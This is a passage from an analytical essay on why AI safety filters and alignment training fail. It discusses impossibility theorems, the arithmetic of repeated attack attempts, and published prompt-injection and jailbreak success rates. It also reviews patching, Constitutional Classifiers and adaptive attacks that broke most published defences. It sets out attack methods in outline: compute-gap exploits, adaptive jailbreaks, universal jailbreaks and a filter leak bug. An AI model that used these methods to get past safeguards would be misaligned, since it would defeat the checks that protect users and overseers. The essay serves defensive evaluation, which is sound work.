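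These figures are upper limits, and the true number could be far lower, partly because many different settings produce the same rule. Littlestone also gives an example where the limit is much too high, in which each candidate rule accepts exactly one input and rejects all others. The learner answers no until it is wrong, and that single mistake identifies the correct rule, however many candidates there were. So the figure of 16 billion shows only that the halving argument gives no useful guarantee for a filter of this size. Nobody could run the algorithm on such a long list of rules, and the usual training methods don't work by deleting rules.

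Littlestone also points out that his bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. An attacker could send the same easy input for any length of time and then switch to one that the learner gets wrong. A filter that has gone a year without a failure may have most of its failures still to come. The learner also needs feedback on each mistake, and an attacker who gets an email past a filter has no reason to report it. He can keep using the same gap until somebody notices.

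Even the figure of 16 billion holds only if a correct rule exists, stays the same, and is on the list. If the right answer about the refund email depends on what the head of department did, no rule that uses only the email's text is correct. If people disagree about whether a chemistry question is harmful, the learner will receive contradictory corrections, and one contradictory pair is enough to delete every rule.

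The correct rule can also change. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. This help is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction. The learner may have deleted the newly correct rule years earlier for being too strict. It would then have to start again with the full list of rules, and the count of mistakes would also restart.

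If the correct rule was never on the list, the learner may go on making mistakes until it has no rules left. Later versions of the model allow the correct rule to differ from the best rule on the list in a few cases, but the learner then makes more mistakes. For a learned filter, whether the list contains the correct rule depends partly on how much the filter can compute in the time it has.

### Rules that a fast filter can't compute

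Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no fast filter can implement the correct rule. In their setting, a filter screens prompts before they reach a powerful model, which responds harmfully to some of them. While training the filter, its designers can send the model any queries they like, but they can't look inside the model. The filter must run significantly faster than the model. It must also let nearly all ordinary prompts through, since otherwise it could block everything.

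The reason given for the speed limit is that a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could simply replace the model. If the filter weren't trustworthy, someone would have to find a way to check it too.

The main theorem in Ball and colleagues' paper states that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter of this kind can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are messages that nobody can read without first doing a set amount of computation. Ball and colleagues treat this as a standard assumption in cryptography. Roughly speaking, the filter fails because it has to skip a calculation that the model has time to do.

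They also proved a result about filters that check the model's output, and this one holds even if the filter takes longer to run than the model. For any model, there is a second model whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can tell those outputs from the first model's. The result only concerns harm that is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly leaving out certain kinds of client. If harm is easy to recognise, they note, building a filter for it is trivial.

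Both theorems show that troublesome models exist, but not that any model now in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but they reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed contrived until somebody exploited them. In 2016, thieves took more than 60 million dollars from contracts on the Ethereum network through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show how likely the same thing is with language models.

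The Quanta Magazine headline, that AI protections "always" contain holes, goes further than this. Greg Gluch told the magazine that the team had started by asking whether anyone can align language models from outside, without understanding how they work inside, and that the answer is a resounding no. He is right if the question is about a method that works for every possible model, but the filter on a particular product might still have no hole of this kind.

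Quanta Magazine also reports that the theory inspired an experiment in which Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues got forbidden answers past the filters of Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. They exploited the same gap in computing power between filter and model, without advanced cryptography. This makes the theorem seem more relevant to practice. But the developers could presumably stop that particular attack with a moderately stronger filter, whereas the theorem concerns attacks that no filter can stop if it uses less computing power than the model.

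The assumptions also show how a company might get around the theorem. It could spend as much computation on checking prompts as on answering them, which would be expensive. It could build a filter that uses the model's internal workings, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Or it could accept only a narrow range of inputs, though most people want more from an LLM than that. The theorem requires harmless prompts to be varied, so it doesn't cover a bank's assistant that responds to twenty fixed requests, much as a staff directory with four possible sort commands is easy to secure.

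### What training leaves in the model

The developer might decide to do without filters and train the harmful behaviour out of the model itself. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, it isn't enough to make the behaviour rare. They describe the model as a mixture of two parts:

```
P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊
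```

*P* is the probability that the model gives to each possible text. *P₋* is a part that behaves badly, *P₊* is a part that behaves well, and *α* is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. Training makes *α* very small. But a prompt changes the weights, a little as evidence makes one explanation more likely and another less likely. The theorem assumes that, however long the prompt gets, the two parts remain different enough that each sentence of a suitable prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by at least *e*^*β* on average.

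With enough sentences, the bad part takes over. Wolf and colleagues proved that there is a prompt that does this with a length of

```
(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β
```

sentences, where the logarithms are natural and *ε* measures how far the model may still be from behaving like its bad part. The important thing is that *α* appears only inside a logarithm. If the developer trains the model until the bad part has a thousandth of its former weight, the formula grows by only log 1000 / *β*, or 6.9/*β* sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated that *β* could be between 5 and 20 for the Llama models and behaviours they looked at. The thousandfold improvement would then add between a third of a sentence and one and a half sentences.

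They compared the theory with a Llama 2 chat model, using agreeableness, a trait much milder than anything a safety filter would target. The model's behaviour turned after roughly three sentences, about as many as the theory predicted. The agreement is only suggestive, because nobody can extract the bad part of a real model and they had to use a separately trained model as a stand-in.

The theorem doesn't apply if *α* is exactly zero, so it wouldn't cover a behaviour that training had removed completely. It also assumes that the bad part keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt is. Another assumption, which Wolf and colleagues admit is a simplification, is that every sentence has a true score for good or bad behaviour. Limiting the length of prompts could in principle protect a well-trained model, since the necessary prompt gets longer as *α* shrinks. But with these estimates, the limit would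 have to be a few sentences, which is too short for someone who wants help with an email thread.

Wolf and colleagues don't consider a model with a separate filter, but another of their results covers a similar system. It writes *n* replies to each prompt and sends only the best behaved, which it is assumed to judge perfectly. This adds only log *n* / *β* sentences to their formula for the length of the attacker's prompt, so a thousand replies help no more than a thousandfold reduction in *α*. The result doesn't carry over directly to filters, because a filter can reject every reply, while this system always has to send one.

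In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) studied the combination of training that makes harmful outputs less likely without making any of them impossible and filters that have limited computation. Dutt tested a range of current models on prompts designed to produce harmful outputs. Giving the filters more computation reduced the rate of harmful outputs, but the rate always levelled off above zero. This fits the theory but can't confirm it, because the rate might level off lower with a different filter, and no experiment of this kind could show that the rate had reached zero for prompts outside the test.

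## How does a rare failure become a dependable attack?

Suppose the filter in front of the email assistant misses 1% of planted emails. An attacker who sends one will probably fail, but he can send more, and he needs only one to get through.

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, then *n* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is

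```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With *p* at 1%, the attacker has a 10% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 99% in 459. If the developer improves the filter until it misses only 0.1%, the attacker needs 4,603 attempts to reach 99%. That tenfold increase matters a lot if somebody is counting the emails, but hardly at all if a program sends them for free.

An attacker can also spread his attempts over many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (the report a developer publishes on a new model) says that an attacker doesn't have to pick a target, because the same email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it. This assumes that an email that works once works everywhere. If the attempts were instead independent, with a 1% success rate, a thousand emails would yield about ten victims.

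### Attempts that depend on each other

For a learned filter, Anthropic's assumption is often closer to the truth. The same text normally gets the same score, so either all thousand copies get past the filter or none do. The 1% is then the share of different attack texts that the filter misses, and the attacker has to write a new one for each attempt. A light rewording will probably score much like the original, so a hundred versions of one email may be far less likely to produce a success than a hundred independent attempts.

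Unlike the filter, the LLM behind it usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so an email that the assistant ignored once may work when the attacker sends it again.

Independence also fails when some tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time on half of an assistant's tasks and never on the other half. The average rate is 1%, for which the formula gives a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts at one task. The attacker's real chance is 87% if he has picked a weak task and zero if he hasn't, which averages 43%. This happens with any mixture of rates because the chance that every attempt fails, (1 − *p*)^*n*, curves upwards as a function of *p*, so its average over unequal rates is at least as large as its value at the average rate. The formula therefore tends to overstate the chance of success for an attacker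 who only repeats the same attack.

In tests reported in Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks in which the model operated a computer through its screen, and 0.54% of all attempts succeeded. Applying the formula to that rate gives a 66% chance of breaking any given task, or about nine of the 14. But all the successes were in a single task, where roughly 15 of the 200 attempts must have worked. The success rate was therefore about 7.5% on that task and zero on the other 13.

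But an attacker can improve his odds by learning from each refusal, dropping what failed and developing whatever came closest. His fiftieth attempt may then be much more likely to succeed than his first, in which case a calculation based on the first attempt's success rate will understate the danger.

### Success rates by number of attempts

Some developers now publish attack success rates for several numbers of attempts, which allows a rough check of the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports these rates from a test by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to assess them. The other figures below come from a newer Gray Swan test. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the success rate on the first attempt.

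| Model | One attempt | More attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older test) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38%, 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 (September 2026) | 0.4% | 3.6% after 10, 4.8% after 15 | 3.9%, 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 0.1% | 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 | 0.7%, 1.0% |

(For Fable 5.1 the prediction uses the unrounded rate, five successes in 7,124 runs.)

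The formula is accurate when the chance of success is small but inaccurate when it is large. It predicts that an attacker will almost always beat Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts, but the actual success rate was 63%. We would expect this gap if some targets are much harder than others. Even so, an attack that works 63% of the time is dependable enough for most purposes.

These tests don't give a 100-attempt figure for the newer models, because Anthropic no longer reports the older test and its replacement stops at 15 attempts. Applying the formula to Fable 5.1 would give about 7% after 100 attempts, subject to the doubts just described. Anthropic has described its results for models released since then more generally. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test it reports. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's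 new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), the smaller Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan test, and most of its remaining weakness was in operating a computer through the screen.

OpenAI has published less data of this kind. VentureBeat found that the company's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, on known attacks, and no figures for repeated attempts. The table's numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic, a competitor, but the test grew out of a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Anthropic notes that it tested Claude without extra protection against injections, while other companies' models may have had some.

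An attack's success depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards on, the success rate for 200 attempts was 57.1%.

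### An average over somebody's attacks

Each of these rates is an average over the attacks that somebody chose to try, so a different attack could still work every time.

The attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September. Between those runs, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks to the test. The September runs also sent some requests to an older model, as the product does, but Anthropic found no sign that this made attacks on this test easier.

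A stronger attacker can make a far bigger difference. Anthropic reports results for two automated attackers from Gray Swan. Both made 200 attempts at each of the same 40 programming tasks. Against Opus 5, the first succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts and the second in 90.93%. Against Claude Sonnet 5, with its reasoning mode off, the rates were 0.15% and 40.30%. The 0.15% comes from 8,000 attempts, so it is a good estimate of the first attacker's success rate, and sampling error can't explain the jump. It was still almost useless for predicting how often the second attacker would succeed.

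Gray Swan had trained both attackers on the same tasks it then used for the test, which Anthropic calls a highly permissive assumption. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and somebody is more likely to notice repeated attempts. So 91% is a poor forecast of how often people will break into Opus 5 in practice. But the result does show that the low rate was not an upper limit on how often an attack could succeed.

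Jailbreak rates are averages too. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on three Claude models using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. The most effective kind of attack, which adjusted its prompts in response to the model's answers, succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Attacks that disguised the request in a fixed way succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5.

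These percentages slightly exaggerate the gap between adaptive and fixed attacks, because the study counts a whole series of adjusted prompts as one attempt but counts each of six disguises for the same request separately. Disguises succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8. Even if each success was for a different request, they would cover about 1% of the list, still far below 8.5%.

The average also hides large differences between subjects. On the two kinds of attack tested on all three models, Fable 5.1 failed 8.2% of the time overall, but about 1% of the time on requests that would invade somebody's privacy and 45.6% of the time on requests for help with psychological manipulation.

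When an adaptive attack worked, it usually worked early. More than half of the successes against each of the Fable models came at the first step, and steps after the third added few. Franco takes this to mean that finding a working jailbreak takes little effort and no human expert. The pattern also fits the idea that some requests are much easier to get through than others. The defence fails almost at once on the easy ones, and the attacker then spends the remaining attempts on requests where it holds.

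The study's exact figures are uncertain for several reasons. Nobody checked the judges' verdicts by hand on a large scale, and the five judges differed widely: one confirmed 20% of the suspected successes and another 66.5%. The attacks on Fable 5.1 used a different attacking model from the earlier rounds, so its higher rate may partly reflect a better attacker. Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the prompts in the shared tests. On the prompts it did answer, the strongest attack succeeded about as often as it did against Opus 4.8 (9.7% and 10.1%). The tests also left out the filters and monitoring that surround the models in real products.

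Franco warns that, with millions of conversations a day, such rates mean a steady stream of harmful answers. That may be right, but the rates apply to deliberate attacks, and most conversations aren't attacks. To estimate how many harmful answers to expect, one would also need to know how many people are attempting attacks.

### What a clean test can prove

Now suppose that a filter has blocked every one of *n* test attacks. It may never fail, or it may fail rarely and have been lucky. A filter with failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual convention, a tester rules out any *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest rate left standing is the solution of

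```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
```

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To claim that it is below one in a million, she needs about three million.

The browser test behind The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 allowed ten attempts in each of its 129 scenarios, so the perfect score with the strongest safeguards on rests on 1,290 attempts. That puts the bound at 0.23%. If the true rate were that high, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding after about 300 independent attempts. But ten attempts at the same scenario probably resemble one another. If each scenario counts as only one trial, the bound rises to 2.3%, and at that rate an attacker would have an even chance after about 30 attempts. The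 true rate could be far below either figure, or even zero.

Even the 6,000 failed attempts in Irarrázaval's email challenge rule out only success rates above 0.05%, and only for attacks like those the participants sent.

A program making one attempt per second would finish three million trials in five weeks. The calculation also assumes that the tester draws her attacks from the same source as future attacks, which is harder to achieve. She can't sample attacks that people will think of next year, and an attacker has every reason to choose one that her sample didn't contain.

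A sample can also be skewed in less obvious ways. When Gray Swan's stronger attacker went after Fable 5.1, the model answered 2,826 requests itself and no attack on those succeeded, which gives a bound of about 0.1%. All the successful attacks went through Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a learned filter suspects a request of involving hacking or biology. It would be tempting to conclude that Fable 5.1 alone is nearly immune. But the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the 2,826 were not a random selection of the attacks. (The case is odd in another way, since a filter meant to prevent one kind of harm was sending requests to a model that was easier to hijack.)

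### Getting more from a small sample

A tester who records only passes and failures misses how likely the model is to fail. If a model refuses a request 999 times out of 1,000, it will almost certainly pass a single trial, but the request is still more dangerous than one the model would refuse a billion times in a row.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these near misses to predict failures that a small test hadn't yet produced. For each query they estimated the probability that the model would give a harmful response. If query *i* has probability *pᵢ*, and the model answers each of *n* queries once, the chance of at least one harmful response is

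```
1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)
```

This is the earlier formula with a separate failure rate for each query. The chance of at least one failure can be high even if every rate is tiny. With 100,000 queries, each with a failure rate of one in 100,000, it is 63%.

Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small sample probably doesn't include the worst ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises. They converted each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plotted the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score. The points for the highest scores lay close to a straight line. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the small sample and extended it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set.

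When the risk at 90,000 queries was forecast from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The 3/*n* rule is much less informative. After 900 trials without a failure, it allows for between zero and about 300 failures in the next 90,000.

A factor of ten is still a wide margin of error, and a forecast, unlike a bound, can be too low. In one set of experiments, the method underestimated the risk from the worst query 34% of the time. To keep costs down, most of the experiments used the probability of one harmful sentence to stand in for harmful answers in general. The largest forecasts covered query sets a thousand times the size of the sample, but companies process billions of queries a day.

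More important for security, Jones and colleagues assumed that later queries come from the same source as the sample and that attackers don't adapt to the model, though they acknowledge that real attackers may. The method therefore seems well suited to failures that ordinary users will eventually encounter. It can't predict how a filter will perform against someone who studies it, just as the test with the first Gray Swan attacker couldn't have predicted the result with the second.

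### Is chance itself the fault?

Computer security relies on chance all the time, so a security measure can depend on chance and still be sound. Willison came close to rejecting all such measures when he objected to AI protections because they are non-deterministic.

A computer picks a 128-bit secret key at random from 2^128 possibilities, about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who makes *n* different guesses finds it with probability *n*/2^128. A machine that had made a trillion guesses a second since the beginning of the universe would have had about a one in 800 million chance of finding the key by now.

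This protection is less than 100%, but presumably Willison wouldn't object to that. The designer knows the chance that a guess will succeed from the way the key was made, without testing any attacks. Every key is equally likely, and a wrong guess eliminates one key and reveals nothing else, so skill doesn't help an attacker choose guesses. This assumes that the computer really chose the key at random and that nobody knows a shortcut that avoids guessing. For a well-studied cipher, people have searched hard for such a shortcut and published their failed attempts.

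Address-space randomisation also relies on a random secret, but a much smaller one. Many attacks exploit a bug that lets the attacker make a program jump to any place in memory he chooses, so he has to know where the useful code is. The operating system can put the code in a different place each time the program starts, so that he has to guess. Shacham and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested this defence on the 32-bit computers of the time. Their attack had to guess only 16 bits, or one position out of 65,536, and broke into a web server in 216 seconds on average.

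The conditions probably suited the attacker, since the server accepted many connections at once and guesses would have taken longer over the internet. But even if each guess had taken a hundred times as long, the attack would have needed only six hours. Moving the code after every wrong guess would only have doubled the average number of guesses, from about 33,000 to about 65,000, because the attacker could no longer rule out positions he had already tried.

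The defence failed because the attacker had too few possibilities to try. Anyone could have calculated both this and the remedy in advance, without collecting examples of attacks. Each additional random bit doubles the attacker's work, so 16 more would have lengthened the attack from 216 seconds to 164 days.

The developer of a learned filter can't make such a calculation, because the filter's miss rate depends on the mixture of attacks in the test. If the filter misses 1% of them, that doesn't mean an attacker has to guess a secret with a hundred equally likely values. Once he finds a kind of email that the filter scores badly, he can use it again and again. The developer can retrain the filter until the rate is 0.01%, but she can't work out in bits how much harder it has become for an attacker to find the next one.

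She might instead limit the number of attempts. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, far fewer than the scheme that Shacham and colleagues defeated, but it protects a bank card reasonably well because the bank blocks the card after three wrong guesses. If the owner chose the PIN at random, a thief has a 0.03% chance of guessing it. A jailbreaker needs an account, and the company can close it after enough suspicious requests, although he may open another. An assistant that reads email from strangers is harder to protect this way, because each attempt can come from a new address and the filter can't count attempts it doesn't detect.

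## Does training on reported attacks stop attacks nobody has reported?

Companies learn of some successful attacks when a researcher reports them or an employee finds them in the logs, and the developer then retrains the filter. How much this helps depends on which other prompts the new filter blocks. If it blocks only the reported one, the attacker can change a few words and carry on. Patching a filter would be more like patching a database query if retraining also blocked kinds of attack that nobody had sent yet.

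### Learning from one example

The best case for patching comes from an experiment on jailbreaks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observed that no defence had stopped every attack, and that people had broken some of the strongest defences within hours of release. They suggested that companies watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after seeing it, instead of trying to build a filter that never fails.

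They tried this with six published jailbreak strategies. The method that worked best goes roughly like this:

1. The developer sees one successful jailbreak for each strategy.
2. A language model tries to write a thousand imitations for each strategy, asking for different kinds of harm.
3. The developer trains the filter on the originals, the imitations and a collection of harmless prompts.
4. She sets the threshold so that the filter refuses about as many prompts as it did before.

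The last step matters because a filter that had simply become stricter would also stop more jailbreaks, at the expense of ordinary users.

The filter was Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and it protected GPT-4o and two smaller models. Retraining cut the success rate of new prompts that used the same six strategies by 99.6% on average. Peng and colleagues also tested an altered version of each strategy, of the sort an attacker might try once the original stopped working, and the success rate of these fell by 93.6%. So out of every thousand jailbreaks that would have worked before retraining, about four still worked if they used the original strategies, and about 64 if they used the altered ones.

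When the filter trained only on the observed jailbreaks, without imitations, attacks from the two test sets together still succeeded about 12% of the time. With a thousand imitations per strategy, this fell to about 1.3%. A developer who adds only the reported prompt to her training examples therefore loses most of the benefit.

Peng and colleagues also tested a defence closer to a list of forbidden phrases. A language model wrote text patterns based on the observed jailbreaks, and ordinary code blocked any prompt that matched one. This cut the success rate of the familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effect against the altered ones than the retrained filter did. The result supports David C's objection to lists, though the objection applies less to a learned filter.

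But the experiment provides only limited evidence about new kinds of attack. Peng and colleagues call the altered attacks "out-of-distribution", a term for data unlike the training examples, but each one modified a strategy that the filter had trained on. A harder test would have trained the filter on five strategies and attacked it with the sixth. The test attacks were also prepared in advance, so nobody adjusted them to the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who learn how the patching works may design attacks around it.

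The approach also depends on somebody noticing the first successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a company can recognise one afterwards, perhaps with a check that is too slow or expensive to run during the conversation. They think rapid patching suits cases where each failure does little harm, such as when an attacker needs a long series of answers and the company can intervene partway through. It may not be enough if a single answer could cause serious damage. The email assistant is in that position, as MOVEit was, because a patch can't bring back stolen data.

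### Inventing the attacks in advance

A developer can generate attacks before release and train on those, without waiting for reports. Anthropic did this to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The system's designers first wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that permits some subjects, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbids others, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote questions and answers of both kinds. Other programs translated and paraphrased these, or disguised them with known jailbreak techniques, and the designers trained two filters on the results. One filter checked the user's prompt, and the other scored the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway.

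The constitution provides some of the specification that learned filters usually lack, since people can read its rules and dispute them. But the filters learn from examples that a language model generated from those rules and don't apply the rules directly, so the developers still have to test whether the filters follow them.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, a practice known as red-teaming. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works for a whole class of requests. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

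One participant did appear to have managed it, but the cause was an error in the software around the filter. The software kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the filter had flagged it. Like SQL mistakes, this error was in a specific place in the code, so a programmer could correct it for every answer, whatever the user had asked.

The early version refused too many harmless requests for general use. Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, which refused over 95% of a set of jailbreaks held out of its training, compared with 14% for the unprotected model. The filters increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. This test is better evidence that a filter can stop attacks missing from its training than the altered strategies in *Rapid Response* are, because it included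 jailbreak attempts that Sharma and colleagues describe as novel. It is hard to say how novel they were, since the training examples already covered many known techniques.

The public test ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions, according to The Decoder. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline universal jailbreak, and two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* counts one universal jailbreak from the test and says that the filters came close to preventing universal jailbreaks altogether.

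When the demo opened, Willison had complained that the goal was a single universal jailbreak. He thought that a jailbreak which worked on only some of the questions would also show worrying gaps. Two teams then collected all eight answers without a universal jailbreak, which lends him some support. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because somebody without training who wanted to make such a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to a great many questions, and a universal jailbreak is the easiest way to get them. That standard is reasonable for weapons but would be a poor one for an email assistant, where an attacker may need only one success.

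### The revision of January 2026

Anthropic kept attacking its own system, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* what testers found in a rebuilt copy of the first version and in three successors. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 in the rebuilt copy. Four of these worked on all eight questions and, by the testers' account, took an average of 27 hours to discover.

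Some attacks worked because the output filter judged an answer without the question, so a harmful answer could look harmless. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate prompt and output filters with a single filter that judges the question and answer together. They used the existing prompt filter for this, without special training. High-risk vulnerabilities became about half as frequent.

This repair owes little to retraining. Like a filter judging the refund email, the old output filter lacked information that more examples would not have supplied. Changing what the filter receives is closer to rewriting the query than to blocking the reported string. But the repair was incomplete. Testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in the new design, and one of them worked on all eight questions, though it took 100 hours to find.

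The single filter also cost 50% more to run than the original pair. The next version saved money by having a cheap filter check every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a better filter. In the final version, the cheap filter is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers the main model produces internally as it writes. The probe costs almost nothing to run because the model produces those numbers anyway. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the more expensive filter, and the system then combines the two filters' scores.

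A probe also shares fewer mistakes with a separate filter than a second filter would. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a filter's than two filters' scores did with each other, and that the probe and a filter together stopped more attacks than either alone. The probe also uses the model's internal workings, so Ball and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it.

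| Version | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a better filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

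The final version withstood about 1,736 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours.

The savings in computing are large, but Anthropic's own summary of them needs some care. Its figure of a 40-fold reduction compares the final version with the expensive single filter, and compared with the first version the reduction is about 29-fold. The fall in refusals is smaller than it looks. Anthropic sets the new rate of 0.05%, measured on a month of real traffic, beside the 0.38% it had originally reported. The rebuilt first version refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than the new design. Both of the intermediate versions refused less than the final one. (Most of the traffic is presumably harmless, so these rates are close to the rate of false positives.)

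The evidence on robustness is weaker than the cost figures. At the first version's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance alone. The evidence is stronger for the three newer versions together, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the first version's rate. Even this assumes that the rounds of testing were comparable, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards as testing went on.

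According to a footnote, testers competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak for the third version in the table, but experts outside that programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. This may matter more than any of these rates, because judged by the reward programme alone, the third version's record on universal jailbreaks was as clean as the final version's.

### Defences that hold still

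These results don't show how a patched filter would fare against an attacker who studied it closely. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They used adaptive attacks, which are tuned to each defence. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

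Three of the twelve defences train the protected model on examples of attacks, much as a developer does when she patches it. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which aims to stop prompt injection, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, which aims to stop jailbreaks, and StruQ, another defence against prompt injection, failed in every test Nasr and colleagues ran.

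Learned filters did little better. The attacks got past Meta's Prompt Guard, Google's Model Armor and a filter from Protect AI more than 90% of the time. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four, let through 71%. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either. Many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously malicious, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of ordinary text.

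People were even more effective than programs. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of the tests, at least one person succeeded on every test, while an automated attack succeeded on 69%. A company that relies only on automated testing could therefore miss attacks that a determined person would find.

The attackers had advantages that a real attacker might lack. Against the filters, the automated attack received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict after each attempt, which makes it much easier to tell whether a change has helped. Nasr and colleagues also allowed generous amounts of computing, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. So a rate of 90% does not predict how often attacks would succeed against a product that reveals only whether it has blocked a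 message. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, as a limited part of a larger defence.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were not among the twelve. But in February 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks for both Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input filter. The attack used about 660,000 queries against Constitutional Classifiers, which cost about $330, and about 800,000 queries against GPT-5's filter, which cost about $210. UK AISI adds that developing the attack sets off many flags, so it would have been harder if the companies had kept closing the attacker's accounts.

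Nasr and colleagues tested published defences that stayed fixed while the attacker responded to them. *Rapid Response* tested the reverse, with fixed attacks and a defender who could respond. Whoever moved last did very well in both experiments, so the results are easier to reconcile than their headline figures suggest. Neither experiment shows what happens over many rounds in which each side keeps reacting to the other.

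In a real product, the developer keeps patching and the attacker keeps adjusting, but each patch follows an attack that has already worked. The attacker can test the patched filter as soon as it is released, and if he gets through again, the developer has to find out before she can respond. How long she takes to find out probably matters as much as how well the retrained filter generalises, and none of these experiments measures it.

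### Too few kinds of attack

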